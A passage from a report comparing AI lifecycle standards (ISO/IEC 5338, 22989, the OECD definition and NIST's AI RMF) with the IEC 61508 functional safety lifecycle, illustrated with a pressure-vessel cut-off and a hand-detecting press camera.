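NIST's framework is older than the OECD's seven phases, but its discussion of the lifecycle builds on earlier OECD work, as Cepeda-Zapata and colleagues note. NIST modified a figure from the OECD's 2022 framework for classifying AI systems. The modified figure shows a ring of six stages: plan and design, collect and process data, build and use model, verify and validate, deploy and use, and operate and monitor.

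The ring encloses what NIST calls dimensions, which are aspects of a system that people can examine separately. Four of them are the application context, the data and input, the AI model, and the task and output. The fifth, people and planet, is at the centre. Each stage belongs to a dimension. Building and verifying both belong to the AI model, and planning and operation both belong to the application context. Grouping planning with operation makes sense because a developer makes assumptions about the context when planning a system and finds out in operation whether they were correct.

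NIST changed the OECD figure mainly to emphasise test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) throughout the lifecycle. A companion chart assigns some form of TEVV to every stage, such as impact assessment in the planning stage and integration testing at deployment. NIST also recommends separating the people who verify a model from those who build it, which is similar to the independence that IEC 61508 requires of assessors. The chart's seventh column, "use or impacted by", covers a system's users and the people it affects, so it describes a group of people more than a period of time.

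Retirement isn't in the ring. NIST deals with it in the part of the framework that contains most of the actual guidance, which has four functions:

- **Govern** covers policies, responsibilities and culture.
- **Map** establishes the context and identifies risks.
- **Measure** analyses and tracks those risks.
- **Manage** decides which risks to act on and how.

The functions are separate from the stages, and a company can return to any of them at any time. With the spam filter, the company might realise during Map that the filter could hide a message from an employee's hospital. In Measure, it would count how often the filter blocks such messages. In Manage, it might decide to move doubtful messages to a separate folder instead of deleting them. Govern covers who may make that decision, as well as procedures for decommissioning systems safely. The company could do all this before it trains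 the filter and again a year after release.

A frontier developer may find this ring easier to use than a fixed sequence, because the developer can identify risks whenever a new skill appears. But it has no point by which the developer must finish identifying them.

NIST has since added to the framework through profiles, which apply it to a particular technology or sector. Its Generative AI Profile of July 2024 lists design, development, deployment, operation and decommissioning as stages at which risks can arise, so it does include retirement. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Neither the profiles nor the requested removals affect the framework's six stages.

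### How far the names vary

Lifecycle models seem to vary more in the wider literature than in these four documents. *AI lifecycle from a data-driven perspective* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, May 2025) reviewed English-language work from 2020 to 2024. It narrowed 22,116 publications to 86 and found twenty different lifecycle models in them. The twenty do not include the OECD, NIST and ISO/IEC models.

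These models have between four and 19 stages. Seven is the most common number, found in six models. The most influential model, CRISP-DM, came from data mining and has six stages. Some of the differences between models come from their purposes. For example, a model for hospitals may include a stage for training the medical staff who will use the system, which a general model would leave out.

Wang and colleagues sorted all these stages into 16 types and found three problems with the names. Authors use different names for the same work, such as "data acquisition" and "data collection". They also use "model evaluation", for example, to mean different things. In some lifecycle models it comes before deployment and means comparing candidate models to choose the best, while in others it comes after deployment and means judging the whole project. Finally, the stages overlap. "Design" can be a single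 stage for designing the model, or a whole phase that runs from identifying the problem to preparing the data.

Another sign of this confusion is that the review's comparison of stages has separate columns for model evaluation and model testing, but none of the twenty models has both, and three have neither. In many cases, the two names probably refer to much the same work.

The table has no column for retirement or for risk or hazard analysis. The models may include such work inside other stages, but it was apparently not common enough as a separate stage to get its own column. At least 13 of the models have a monitoring stage, although CRISP-DM does not.

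Wang and colleagues respond with their own lifecycle, which has three phases (design, develop and deploy) and ten stages. It may well be clearer than the twenty existing ones, but it also adds to their number.

Because the stage names are unreliable, the table below aligns the four main models by the work done in each stage. The match is approximate. For example, the OECD and NIST group design with planning, while ISO/IEC groups it with development. The ISO/IEC 5338 column shows the standard's example stages, since its users may choose others.

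| Work | ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | ISO/IEC 5338 (2023) | OECD (2024) | NIST AI RMF 1.0 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to build | Inception | Inception | Plan and design | Plan and design |
| Obtaining data | Design and development | Design and development | Collect and process data | Collect and process data |
| Making the model | Design and development | Design and development | Build and/or adapt models | Build and use model |
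| Testing before release | Verification and validation | Verification and validation | Test, evaluate, verify and validate | Verify and validate |
| Release | Deployment | Deployment | Make available for use/deploy | Deploy and use |
| Running the system | Operation and monitoring | Operation and monitoring | Operate and monitor | Operate and monitor |
| Repeated testing in use | Continuous validation, if the system keeps learning | Continuous validation, with or without continuous learning | No separate phase | No separate stage; testing throughout |
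| Reviewing and revising | Re-evaluation | Re-evaluation | No separate phase; phases repeat | No separate stage |
| Ending use | Retirement | Retirement | Retire/decommission | No stage; covered under Govern |

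## Do these documents demand the same things of a developer?

Most stages in the AI documents have a rough counterpart in IEC 61508, but IEC 61508 places very different duties on a developer. ISO/IEC 5338 mainly governs how a company organises its work, while IEC 61508 also specifies what that work must achieve.

Lifecycles have traditionally served two aims, according to *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of an ISO/IEC technical report on AI and functional safety. Some, such as those in ISO/IEC 22989 and 5338, give a project a defined set of processes and help the people involved to communicate. Others, such as the one in IEC 61508, identify what people must do in each phase to reach a certain level of functional safety. The phases in IEC 61508 have compulsory inputs, activities and outputs.

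A company could carry out every process in ISO/IEC 5338 and still produce a dangerous system, because the standard sets no limit on the remaining risk. Under IEC 61508, a safety function that doesn't reduce risk by the required amount does not conform, however well the company organised its work.

### What conformity means

To conform to ISO/IEC 5338, a company has to implement all of the standard's processes, activities and tasks. It can leave out an irrelevant one but must justify and document the omission, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text. For example, a company that collects all its own data and buys nothing could omit the acquisition process and give that as its reason. The company can also choose its lifecycle.

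These rules are strict about coverage but much less strict about depth. For example, a company can consider one of the standard's AI-specific points and then decide against it. Quality assurance should suit the system's use, including how much autonomy the system has and how much its output matters, but the company decides what is suitable.

IEC 61508 takes part of that decision away from the company, because its requirements become stricter as the SIL rises. IEC's draft of the new Part 3 has a compulsory annex on choosing software techniques. At a high SIL, for example, testers would normally have to exercise every branch of the code. The assessor must also be more independent at higher SILs. An independent colleague is enough at the lowest level, but the highest requires a separate organisation.

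A company can use the OECD's definition of a lifecycle but can't conform to it, and it can adopt whichever parts of NIST's framework it finds useful.

### Testing before release

Suppose the owner of the heated pressure vessel wants to change the heater cut-off, which currently acts at 8 bar. A small trained model would read the pressure, temperature and heater current, and switch off the heater when it predicts a dangerous rise. The company has 10,000 recordings of the vessel in operation, 40 of which contain a dangerous rise.

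Under ISO/IEC 5338, the team first decides how often the model must be right and for which inputs. The standard's example is a model that tells cats from dogs in 90% of daytime photographs that show the whole animal. The test data should preferably come from a different source than the training data. The standard cites a model that seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to detect snow, because all the wolf pictures were taken in winter.

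If the company requires the right answer on 99% of its recordings, a model that never switches off the heater would pass, scoring 99.6%. ISO/IEC 5338 recommends choosing metrics carefully, and a competent team would count missed dangerous rises separately. But the team doesn't have to convince an independent assessor that its pass mark is good enough.

An annex to the standard describes a system for inspecting wind turbine blades, in which a model marks areas for people to examine. The team puts the model into use once the marked areas contain at least 95% of the defects and cover no more than 20% of the product. The annex doesn't explain why missing up to one defect in twenty is acceptable. It also reports that no example of validation was found in the collection of use cases it draws on.

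Under IEC 61508, the hazard analysis sets the pass mark. Suppose the analysis allows the cut-off to fail at most once in 1,000 dangerous rises. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, the company would need about 3,000 representative dangerous rises without a failure, and it has 40. It could simulate the rest, but would then have to show that the simulation behaves like the vessel.

Even 3,000 successes would be only part of the evidence. The draft of Part 3 also includes a validation plan, module tests, integration tests and a functional safety assessment, and the team should be able to trace each safety requirement through to the software. Such tracing can be difficult for a trained model. In TR 5469's example, "detect all pedestrians" is a clear safety goal, but it is hard to specify everyone who counts as a pedestrian, including people in wheelchairs.

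| Document | Evidence before release | Who sets the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Planned tests linked to safety requirements, records of development methods, independent assessment | Engineers, based on the hazard analysis |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | Statistical results on separate test data, records of the processes | The company, in agreement with its stakeholders |
| OECD Recommendation | None specified; testing is one phase in a definition | Not specified |
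| NIST AI RMF | Documented test sets, metrics and tools, preferably with reviewers who did not build the model | The company, based on its own risk tolerance |

### How ISO/IEC 5338 deals with safety

ISO/IEC 5338 leaves most safety matters to other documents. For general risk management, it refers companies to ISO/IEC 23894, whose objectives include fairness, privacy, reliability and transparency. But it says ISO/IEC 23894 isn't meant for managing safety or security risks specifically. A company with safety objectives should therefore also consider the standards for its own field, such as ISO 14971 for medical devices.

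ISO/IEC 5338 refers to TR 5469 for functional safety, but lists it in the bibliography rather than among the documents that a company must follow. A company can therefore conform to ISO/IEC 5338 without reading TR 5469.

The standard has stricter requirements for records. If an AI system is "related to safety", the company must keep an audit trail that includes the origin of the data, the risk analysis and the decisions people made. One suggestion is to store the system's past decisions with a reference to the model that produced them. The company must also consider AI-specific measurements, such as the probability of a wrong output.

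The audit trail could help an investigator by showing which version of the model was running on the night the vessel's heater stayed on, but it wouldn't have switched the heater off. The standard also doesn't set a maximum probability of a wrong output. It has no definition of its own for "related to safety", so a chatbot developer could plausibly decide that these rules don't apply.

### Technology classes and usage levels

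TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, gives engineers information but sets no requirements of its own. At the time, mature functional safety standards didn't cover AI, and some explicitly prohibited it. The report starts from a traditional safety lifecycle and adapts it, and the system has to be as safe with AI as without it.

The report sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I is technology that engineers can develop and review using existing functional safety standards.
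- Class II doesn't fully fit those standards, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough.
- Class III doesn't fit them either, and nobody knows of additional methods that would be sufficient.

A component is easier to justify when people understand what it models. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024, first edition), a model based on a known scientific relationship can be transparent and complete enough to show that it is compatible with safety requirements. The relationship between steam's temperature and pressure would be a good example. Justifying a component is much harder when no scientific model of the behaviour exists, which is often why people use machine learning.

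One system can contain components of different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, because engineers can review them like other code, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

For a class II component, engineers choose the properties it needs, the methods for achieving them and the criteria for accepting the result. An annex sorts some of these methods into levels by how demanding the requirements are. For robustness, the lowest level includes cross-validation, repeatedly splitting the data into different training and test sets. The middle level adds training on inputs designed to mislead the model. The highest adds techniques such as calculating how far an input can change before the model's answer might change. IEC 61508 similarly requires more rigour at higher SILs.

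The report also assigns a usage level based on how close the AI is to the safety function. The examples below apply these levels to the pressure vessel.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, with automated decisions possible | A model switches off the heater |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automated decisions | A model looks for signs that the pressure sensor is failing |
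| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A model writes the code that switches off the heater |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot make them | A model writes the code that displays sensor faults |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A model controls the normal temperature, and its mistakes make the cut-off act more often |
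| D | Separate from the safety function, with no effect on it | A model drafts the plant's newsletter on an isolated computer |

At level D, existing safety concepts are enough for all three classes. At every other level, class II needs additional requirements and, according to the report, no known methods are suitable for class III. Only level D allows a model to keep learning during operation.

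### TS 22440 and the new edition of IEC 61508

ISO and IEC are now writing requirements to go with these classes in a technical specification, TS 22440. Part 1 contains the requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page, describes it as for use with functional safety standards, so it won't replace IEC 61508. Part 2 contains guidance, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, and Part 3 contains examples. The ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee on functional safety have formed a joint working group to write the specification, according to BSI's notice for Part 3.

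The ISO/IEC specification *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* is unfinished. The voting and comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and at least that part probably needs another ballot before publication.

The third edition of IEC 61508 will depend on this work. Under the draft scope of Part 1, the standard applies on its own to class I software and in combination with TS 22440 to class II. The final text's clarification about AI suggests that this rule remains. But if the new edition appears in early 2027 and TS 22440 is late, the rule for class II will refer to a document that hasn't been published yet.

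Class III appears only in a note, which allows engineers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs class III software. The chips could then have a safety rating, but the model running on them could not. The draft scope doesn't explicitly forbid class III software, but it offers companies no way to claim conformity for it.

### ISO/PAS 8800

The car industry already has a document that joins the two kinds of lifecycle. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI safety in road vehicles and works alongside ISO 26262, the industry's functional safety standard. An ISO draft has a clause mapping its layers to those of ISO 26262 and ISO/IEC 22989.

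*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) examines how an independent assessor could apply the two car standards to a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge. A wrong estimate can lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, uncontrolled heating. ISO 26262 covers the whole vehicle function and its conventional parts, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and the trained model inside it.

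ISO/PAS 8800 keeps the safety lifecycle's chain of requirements but lets engineers revise it after they see what the model can do. Engineers derive safety requirements from the vehicle function and allocate some of them to the AI system. If the model can't meet those requirements, they can change the design around it, for example by restricting the operating conditions or adding a different kind of sensor.

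In the battery example, a simple monitor without AI checks the voltage and temperature and can block a dangerous estimate. The monitor doesn't catch every kind of failure, so the model still has some safety requirements of its own. Skoglund and colleagues propose testing these partly by feeding the model disturbed sensor readings. Their approach seems sound for a battery, but it relies on knowing what the model is for and which of its errors are dangerous.

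### Is a frontier model in class III?

None of these documents assigns a class to frontier models in general. Strictly, a frontier model has no class until someone chooses a use for it, because engineers select the required properties separately for each application.

Suppose the vessel's owner uses a frontier model to report from photographs whether a pressure gauge reads above 8 bar. The inputs and the correct answers are now well defined, and the company could test the model on many thousands of photographs. There is a reasonable case for putting this use in class II.

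The case for class III is probably stronger. Robustness guarantees are still difficult to extend to large networks, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of TR 5469. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) conclude in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that nobody can yet expect formal proofs of safety for complex AI systems. They also argue that fine-tuning makes earlier validation obsolete because it changes the model's weights. The owner would therefore have to repeat the tests with every new version, and usually couldn't inspect the training data.

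A broader use, such as running the whole plant, would be harder still, because nobody could list all the situations to test. Class III therefore seems right for most safety functions that a frontier model might perform. That could change, since TR 5469 states only that methods were missing at the time of publication.

A frontier model is more likely to write the code for the cut-off than to operate it. This is usage level B, and the report still identifies no suitable methods for class III models at that level. That looks too strict, because engineers can review and test the finished code in the usual way. The draft of the new Part 3 has a compulsory annex on confidence in software development tools, which may offer a more practical route.

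The classes are much less useful for the dangerous capabilities that frontier developers test for. If a chatbot helps someone plan a cyberattack, the developer has no equipment under control and no safety function to analyse. The closest usage level would be D, the least demanding, because the chatbot isn't connected to a safety system. The classes therefore give a frontier developer little help in deciding whether to release a model, though a plant owner can use them to decide whether to rely on one.

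## Which safety phases do the AI lifecycle models merge or leave out?

The four AI lifecycle models match IEC 61508 poorly in its first eight phases, where engineers work out what could go wrong and plan what to do about it, and none has a separate stage or process for any of these phases. They do match it well in the phases where people build, install and run a system.

The table below compares the AI lifecycle models with IEC 61508 phase by phase. In Part 1 of IEC 61508, the phases run from clause 7.2 (concept) to clause 7.17 (decommissioning). The numbers in the ISO/IEC 5338 column are that standard's clause numbers, and the NIST column uses both the framework's functions and its stages. "Present" means the AI lifecycle model has a separate stage or process for the work. "Merged" means the work would fit into something broader, and "absent" means the document names nothing that would clearly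 include it.

| IEC 61508 phase | ISO/IEC 22989 | ISO/IEC 5338 | OECD | NIST AI RMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Concept | Merged: inception | Merged: business or mission analysis (6.4.1) | Merged: plan and design | Merged: Map |
| 2. Overall scope definition | Absent | Merged: risk management (6.3.4) | Absent | Merged: Map |
| 3. Hazard and risk analysis | Merged: risk management beside the stages | Merged: risk management (6.3.4) | Merged: risk management in every phase | Merged: Map, Measure |
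| 4. Overall safety requirements | Merged: inception | Merged: stakeholder needs and requirements (6.4.2) | Merged: plan and design | Merged: Map |
| 5. Safety requirements allocation | Absent | Merged: system architecture definition (6.4.4) | Absent | Merged: Manage |
| 6. Operation and maintenance planning | Absent | Merged: project planning (6.3.1) | Merged: plan and design | Merged: plan and design |
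| 7. Safety validation planning | Absent | Merged: project planning (6.3.1) | Merged: plan and design | Merged: plan and design |
| 8. Installation and commissioning planning | Absent | Merged: project planning (6.3.1) | Merged: plan and design | Merged: plan and design |
| 9. Electronic system safety requirements | Merged: design and development | Present: system requirements definition (6.4.3) | Merged: plan and design | Merged: plan and design |
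| 10. Realisation | Present: design and development | Present: implementation, integration (6.4.9, 6.4.10) | Present: build and/or adapt models | Present: build and use model |
| 11. Other risk reduction measures | Absent | Merged: risk management (6.3.4) | Absent | Merged: Manage |
| 12. Installation and commissioning | Present: deployment | Present: transition (6.4.12) | Present: make available for use/deploy | Present: deploy and use |
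| 13. Safety validation | Merged: verification and validation | Present: validation (6.4.13) | Merged: test, evaluate, verify and validate | Merged: verify and validate |
| 14. Operation, maintenance and repair | Present: operation and monitoring | Present: operation, maintenance (6.4.15, 6.4.16) | Present: operate and monitor | Present: operate and monitor |
| 15. Modification and retrofit | Present: re-evaluation | Merged: maintenance (6.4.16) | Absent: earlier phases repeat | Merged: Manage |
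| 16. Decommissioning or disposal | Present: retirement | Present: disposal (6.4.17) | Present: retire/decommission | Merged: Govern |

These are judgements, and most are generous. The OECD names a "plan and design" phase but doesn't describe it, so a company could write all three safety plans in that phase, or none of them, and still fit the definition.

ISO/IEC 5338 has no phases marked absent because it adopts nearly all the processes of general systems engineering. But it merges some phases, and an ordinary AI system helps to show how much is lost as a result. Suppose a factory has a press that stamps metal sheets. A camera points down at the opening, and a trained model checks each image for a hand. If the model finds one, a controller cuts the drive and applies the brake.

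### Hazard analysis becomes part of risk management

IEC 61508 places the hazard analysis before the safety requirements, because engineers write the requirements from its results. ISO/IEC 5338 makes finding hazards part of risk management, which continues throughout the system's life. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, the system requirements should take the results of risk management into account, and a company also considers risks at inception, when it decides whether to use AI. But the standard sets no point by which the hazard analysis must be complete enough to write requirements from.

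A continuous process has an advantage when someone discovers a new hazard years into operation, because the work of identifying and treating hazards is already under way. IEC 61508 can also handle such a discovery, through its modification phase and a return to the hazard analysis.

The more serious loss is that the analysis starts from the AI system rather than from the dangerous equipment. Risk assessment under ISO/IEC 5338 covers "all risks associated with the AI system". In the factory, the AI system is the camera, but it is the press that can crush a hand. A developer listing the camera's risks would probably include missed hands, needless stops, and pictures of workers kept for too long. The developer could easily forget a technician who reaches in from behind the press, outside the camera's view, because the camera is working correctly. Under IEC 61508, engineers start with the press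 and assume it has no protection, so they have to look for every way a hand could get in.

The OECD Recommendation comes closer to IEC 61508 in the range of situations it covers. It calls for AI systems that function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, without unreasonable safety risks. An IEC 61508 hazard analysis covers much the same conditions, but it also requires engineers to write down the hazardous events.

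ISO/IEC 5338 suggests ways to limit harm when nobody has time to check a model's decision. A company can set fixed limits, such as a rule that a car never opens its boot automatically at high speed, even if the driver seems to have asked for it. It can also add dangerous situations to the training data and tests. These measures would improve the camera but would not help the technician behind the press.

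### Safety requirements lose their own list

Under ISO/IEC 5338, the overall safety requirements would be grouped with everything else that users, customers and regulators need. The team then turns these needs into measurable system requirements. The standard lists points to consider at that step, with separate entries for fairness, privacy and security but none for safety. The list mentions safety only under unexpected behaviour, where one suggestion is to add fixed rules around the model.

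Requirements can also change to fit the model. The standard's list of new types of decision that AI brings includes updating the specification and the contract "to reflect the learned behaviour". This is fairly harmless for a film recommender. But suppose the specification requires detecting hands in any glove, and the trained model often misses black ones. The developer could propose removing black gloves from the specification, and a factory manager who wants the press running might agree. Under IEC 61508, the requirement comes from the hazard, which is the same whatever the model has learned, so the factory would have to enforce a ban on black gloves or add another protection.

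Allocation fits best under architecture definition. That process works well for dividing requirements between the camera, the model and the controller, but it is less suited to assigning them to a fence that another company puts up around the press.

The fence could appear in the risk treatment plan instead. IEC 61508 doesn't explain how to build a fence either, and its phase 11 is little more than a placeholder. But because that phase is in the lifecycle diagram, people using the standard are less likely to forget that the best protection might not be electronic.

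### Three safety plans become one project plan

Project planning in ISO/IEC 5338 covers scope, tasks, deliverables, schedule and resources. The team revises the plan regularly and includes continuous validation in it.

A good project plan could contain everything from phases 6 to 8, but it may be written mainly for the people who deliver the system. The phase 6 plan is for the people who will run the system for the next fifteen years. In the factory, they need to know how often to test the camera with a dummy hand, who may switch it off to clear a jam, and what protects people while it is off. The camera's developer may have moved to another project by the time they ask.

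ISO/IEC 5338 partly makes up for this elsewhere by recommending that the company consider early on what data the system will meet in operation and design suitable measurements for monitoring. These recommendations cover the model quite well but not the brake.

### Installation, and four meanings of "validation"

All four models include installation, as either deployment or transition. In ISO/IEC 5338, transition also includes support staff and user training, so it resembles commissioning in IEC 61508.

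The stages in all four AI lifecycle models put validation before deployment, whereas IEC 61508 and the process catalogue in ISO/IEC 5338 put it after.

An annex to ISO/IEC 5338 presents the order "evaluate, transition, validate, execute" as one observed in a collection of use cases, but it also reports that the collection contains no example of transition or validation. The use cases therefore support this order less strongly than the annex suggests.

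The order matters a lot for the press, because a camera that worked in the laboratory might be mounted too close to the machine or facing a window that lets in the evening sun. It matters little for a web service, since its developer can run identical software on a test server.

The word "validation" hides much of this disagreement. The table applies its four meanings to the press camera.

| Term | What people would do with the press camera | When |
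|---|---|---|
| Safety validation (IEC 61508) | Push a dummy hand into the installed press and check that it stops as the overall safety requirements demand | After installation, before operation |
| Validation (ISO/IEC 5338) | Check that the system does what the factory wanted in actual use, including that it rarely stops production for no reason | After transition in the catalogue, before deployment in the example stages |
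| Continuous validation (ISO/IEC 5338) | Check whether new images differ from the training images, and retest the model on up-to-date examples | Repeatedly during operation |
| Use of validation data (machine learning) | Compare several candidate models on one set of images and keep the best | During development |

ISO/IEC 5338 adds to the confusion. Under the standard, developers use validation data to tune a model in the implementation process and also in verification. Under a separate clause on data preparation, they prepare *test* data for "testing or validation".

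So a claim that the camera "reached 99.5% in validation" could refer to the weakest evidence of the four. If the team chose the model because it scored best on those images, that score is probably slightly too high.

The ordinary validation process could have helped here, but its AI-specific advice has little to do with validation. The advice consists of a suggestion that companies new to AI run a proof-of-concept project, and a passage about monitoring and model updates that also appears word for word under transition and operation.

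### What the camera's developer would not write down

If a competent developer followed only ISO/IEC 5338, the file on the camera would be thorough. It would include the origin of the images, the training experiments, an accuracy requirement for stated lighting conditions, a time limit for processing each image, results on test images from a different factory, and a plan for detecting drift. Because the system is clearly related to safety, the file would also include a risk analysis and an audit trail.

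Under IEC 61508, the factory would need several further records, which nothing in the AI standard would prompt the developer to write:

- a list of the ways the press can injure someone when it has no protection at all;
- the overall safety function, such as "no hand reaches the closing die", in words that do not assume a camera;
- the maximum rate of dangerous failure, and the reasoning behind it;
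- a decision on what the camera will do, and what a fence or a two-handed start control will do;
- a plan for testing the complete system, including the brake, for as long as the press is in use.

The failure rate is the most important omission, because an accuracy figure cannot replace it. Suppose the model finds the hand in 99.5% of images that contain one, and a hand appears in five images before it is too late to stop the press. If the model's errors were independent, it would miss all five only about 3 times in a trillion. But a model that misses a black glove in one image will probably miss it in the next four too. In the worst case, every miss repeats this way, and the camera fails in one of every 200 dangerous reaches.

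Operators reach into this press often, so the target would be a failure rate per hour. A camera that detects 99.5% of dangerous reaches misses one in 200. If someone reaches in dangerously once per eight-hour shift, that is one failure every 1,600 hours. In Fowler's table of targets, SIL 2, the level in IEC's blade example, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The developer's file could report 99.5% without anyone noticing that the camera might fall short by a factor of about 600.

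The stopping time could cause a similar problem. IEC's introductory guide defines a safety-related system as everything needed to carry out the safety function, from the sensor to the final actuator, which here is the brake. Suppose the camera, model and controller together take 120 milliseconds to react, and the brake takes another 180. A hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 60 centimetres in those 300 milliseconds, so the camera must detect it at least 60 centimetres from the die.

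Five years later, the worn brake takes 250 milliseconds, so the hand travels 74 centimetres before the press stops. The images have not changed and the model is as accurate as before, so continuous validation does not detect the wear. An annual stopping test under the phase 6 plan would have detected it.

Fowler also separates two ways a protection can fail: it may not act when it should, or it may act wrongly and create a new danger. Missed hands are the first kind. The second could happen if a sheet of metal hides a hand and the press restarts automatically because the model no longer sees it. A developer who measures accuracy image by image might count this as one more missed hand. Fowler's reading of phase 9 calls for describing how the system behaves in all the equipment's modes of operation, which would include restarting.

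The two traditions also have different priorities when the camera is retired. ISO/IEC 5338 considers safety in disposal, but its additions for AI concern data, such as deleting images that could identify workers. IEC 61508 would require the factory to check what protects people if the camera is removed but the press remains. NIST's framework mentions decommissioning under Govern and again under Manage, where it is one of the things a monitoring plan should cover.

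### How much other standards restore

ISO/IEC 5338 can fairly be defended on the grounds that nobody should build a press camera with a lifecycle standard alone. It refers companies to TR 5469 and is meant to be used alongside lifecycle standards for their own field, such as IEC 62304 for medical software. It deliberately leaves the missing safety phases to these other documents, and how well that works depends on which standard a company adds.

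ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management, would give the factory a more systematic risk assessment and a risk treatment plan. This would strengthen the hazard analysis and make the assessment or plan more likely to include the fence. But ISO/IEC 23894 isn't a safety standard, so a company can't rely on it to set the maximum failure rate or to prove that the camera meets that rate.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI work. It could help settle who is responsible for the camera, as IEC 61508 requires under management of functional safety. It restores little of the sixteen-phase sequence, because it applies more to the organisation than to one machine. ISO/IEC 5338 describes itself as the supplement to ISO/IEC 42001 for the details of lifecycle processes, so a company that turns to ISO/IEC 42001 for the missing phases may be directed back to ISO/IEC 5338.

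Adding IEC 61508 would restore every missing row, at least on paper. The factory would analyse the press, set the failure rate and allocate the requirements, and the developer would use ISO/IEC 5338 to build the model. The two standards should probably be used together this way. But the factory has to bring in IEC 61508 before the developer fixes the model's requirements, or the hazard analysis will come too late to influence them.

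Even then, a functional safety standard can miss hazards that occur when nothing has broken. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. A model judges from sensor data whether the road is suitable, and the driver remains responsible throughout.

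A team at the chip company Qualcomm first analysed what would happen if the feature switched on by mistake. Under the car standard ISO 26262, the result was "quality management", which means that ordinary quality control is enough and the function gets no safety integrity level. The team then repeated the analysis under ISO 21448, which covers hazards from the limits of a function that is working as designed, and found a hazard that needed further assessment. The model could mistake an unsuitable road for a suitable one, and the driver would let go of the wheel at the wrong moment. To address this, the team adds a requirement to confirm the car's location with different kinds of sensors.

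Abbaspour and colleagues argue from an example they haven't tested. They report no accidents and assume that the remaining risk is above the acceptable limit. Still, the gap they describe seems real, and it could appear in the factory. The camera that stops the press would get a safety integrity level, but a second model that only displays a message when the press has finished its cycle might not. If the message is wrong, the operator may reach in, so the hazard analysis has to cover what people do with a model's output as well as what the model controls.

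The reply also works only if there is a safety standard to add. The factory has one because it has a press, but a chatbot's developer has no obvious equivalent.

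## What do the AI lifecycle models add?

ISO/IEC 5338 adds three processes to ordinary systems engineering: AI data engineering, knowledge acquisition and continuous validation. They are useful because a trained model's behaviour comes largely from its data, and an unchanged model can still go out of date. Safety engineers can probably learn more from these three processes than from anything else in the AI documents.

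### AI data engineering

This process has seven activities, which the table applies to the camera that looks for hands in a metal press.

| Activity | What the camera's developer might do |
|---|---|
| Acquire or select data | Film the press at work, and film actors reaching into a press with its power off |
| Label the data | Mark each image "hand" or "no hand" |
| Explore the data | Look through the images and notice that nearly all come from the day shift |
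| Assess data quality | Count the images with dark gloves, tools and evening sun |
| Document lineage and provenance | Record which factory each image came from and how the team processed it |
| Clean, merge and prepare the data | Delete useless images, and rotate others to get more examples |
| Protect sensitive data | Limit access to images that show workers' faces |

The wolf model that had learned to detect snow shows why the source of the data matters. The fault was in the pictures, so neither a review of the program nor a test on pictures from the same winter would have found it. Likewise, if every actor wore clean blue gloves, the press camera's model might learn to look for blue.

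Data acquisition can also continue after release. The standard's example is a model that predicts land prices, which needs recent sales data as the market changes. The developer should also retire old sales data that no longer reflects the market.

People who label data should know the subject and be trained in the labelling tool. In the factory, a press operator could tell a glove from an oily rag more reliably than a stranger could.

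According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, training data should preferably have the same balance of cases as the system will meet in use, but developers also need to consider rare cases. These aims conflict for the press camera. Almost every image from normal work shows no hand in danger, so a dataset with a realistic balance would contain very few examples of the hazard the camera is meant to detect.

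Lineage describes where data came from, what people did to it and where it moved. Provenance is the record of the sources and systems that produced the data. With both, a team can trace an error back to its source and forward to every affected version of the product. If one factory labelled its images carelessly, the developer could find out which cameras run a model trained on those images.

Data preparation includes filtering, and the standard lists several reasons to remove data: it may be useless, exceed what the team needs, introduce unwanted bias, break privacy law or need protection from unauthorised access. The list doesn't include data from which a model could learn something dangerous. This omission matters a great deal for a frontier model but not for the camera, because no picture of a hand is dangerous to learn from.

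None of the seven activities starts from a hazard. The car industry's ISO/PAS 8800 goes further and includes a safety analysis of the data in its dataset lifecycle. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that it also links each AI safety requirement to dataset requirements in both directions. For the press, the safety requirement "detect hands in any glove" would lead to a dataset requirement for enough images of black gloves. Anyone who later wanted to delete those images could see which safety requirement depends on them.

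### Knowledge acquisition

Knowledge acquisition means finding, collecting and refining knowledge, and putting it into a form that a knowledge-based system can process. The idea comes from expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. A "knowledge engineer" might interview doctors and write down rules such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis", and the program would have only the rules the engineer wrote down.

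Under ISO/IEC 5338, a team first decides what knowledge it needs and how recent that knowledge must be. The team then reads publications, analyses data, and interviews or observes experts. It stores the results so that others can trace each result to its source.

Hand-written models still depend on this process. It has a smaller role in machine learning, where it guides the choice and preparation of data and the design of the model. The process is not on the standard's list of key steps for machine learning.

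The process could be more useful for the press camera than that omission suggests. In an hour of interviews, operators might mention that technicians sometimes reach in from behind the press. But because the stated purpose is to gather knowledge for creating the model, an interviewer might ask what gloves and tools look like without asking how people get hurt.

Frontier models learn from text much of what knowledge engineers used to write down. Experts are still useful for judging the models' answers and deciding which knowledge is dangerous.

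### Continuous validation

A team detects data drift by comparing new inputs with the training data. It detects concept drift, a change in which answers are correct, by testing the model on updated examples or looking for unusual changes in the model's outputs. The team also monitors other requirements that may change, such as speed and fairness. It logs the results and decides whether to retrain the model.

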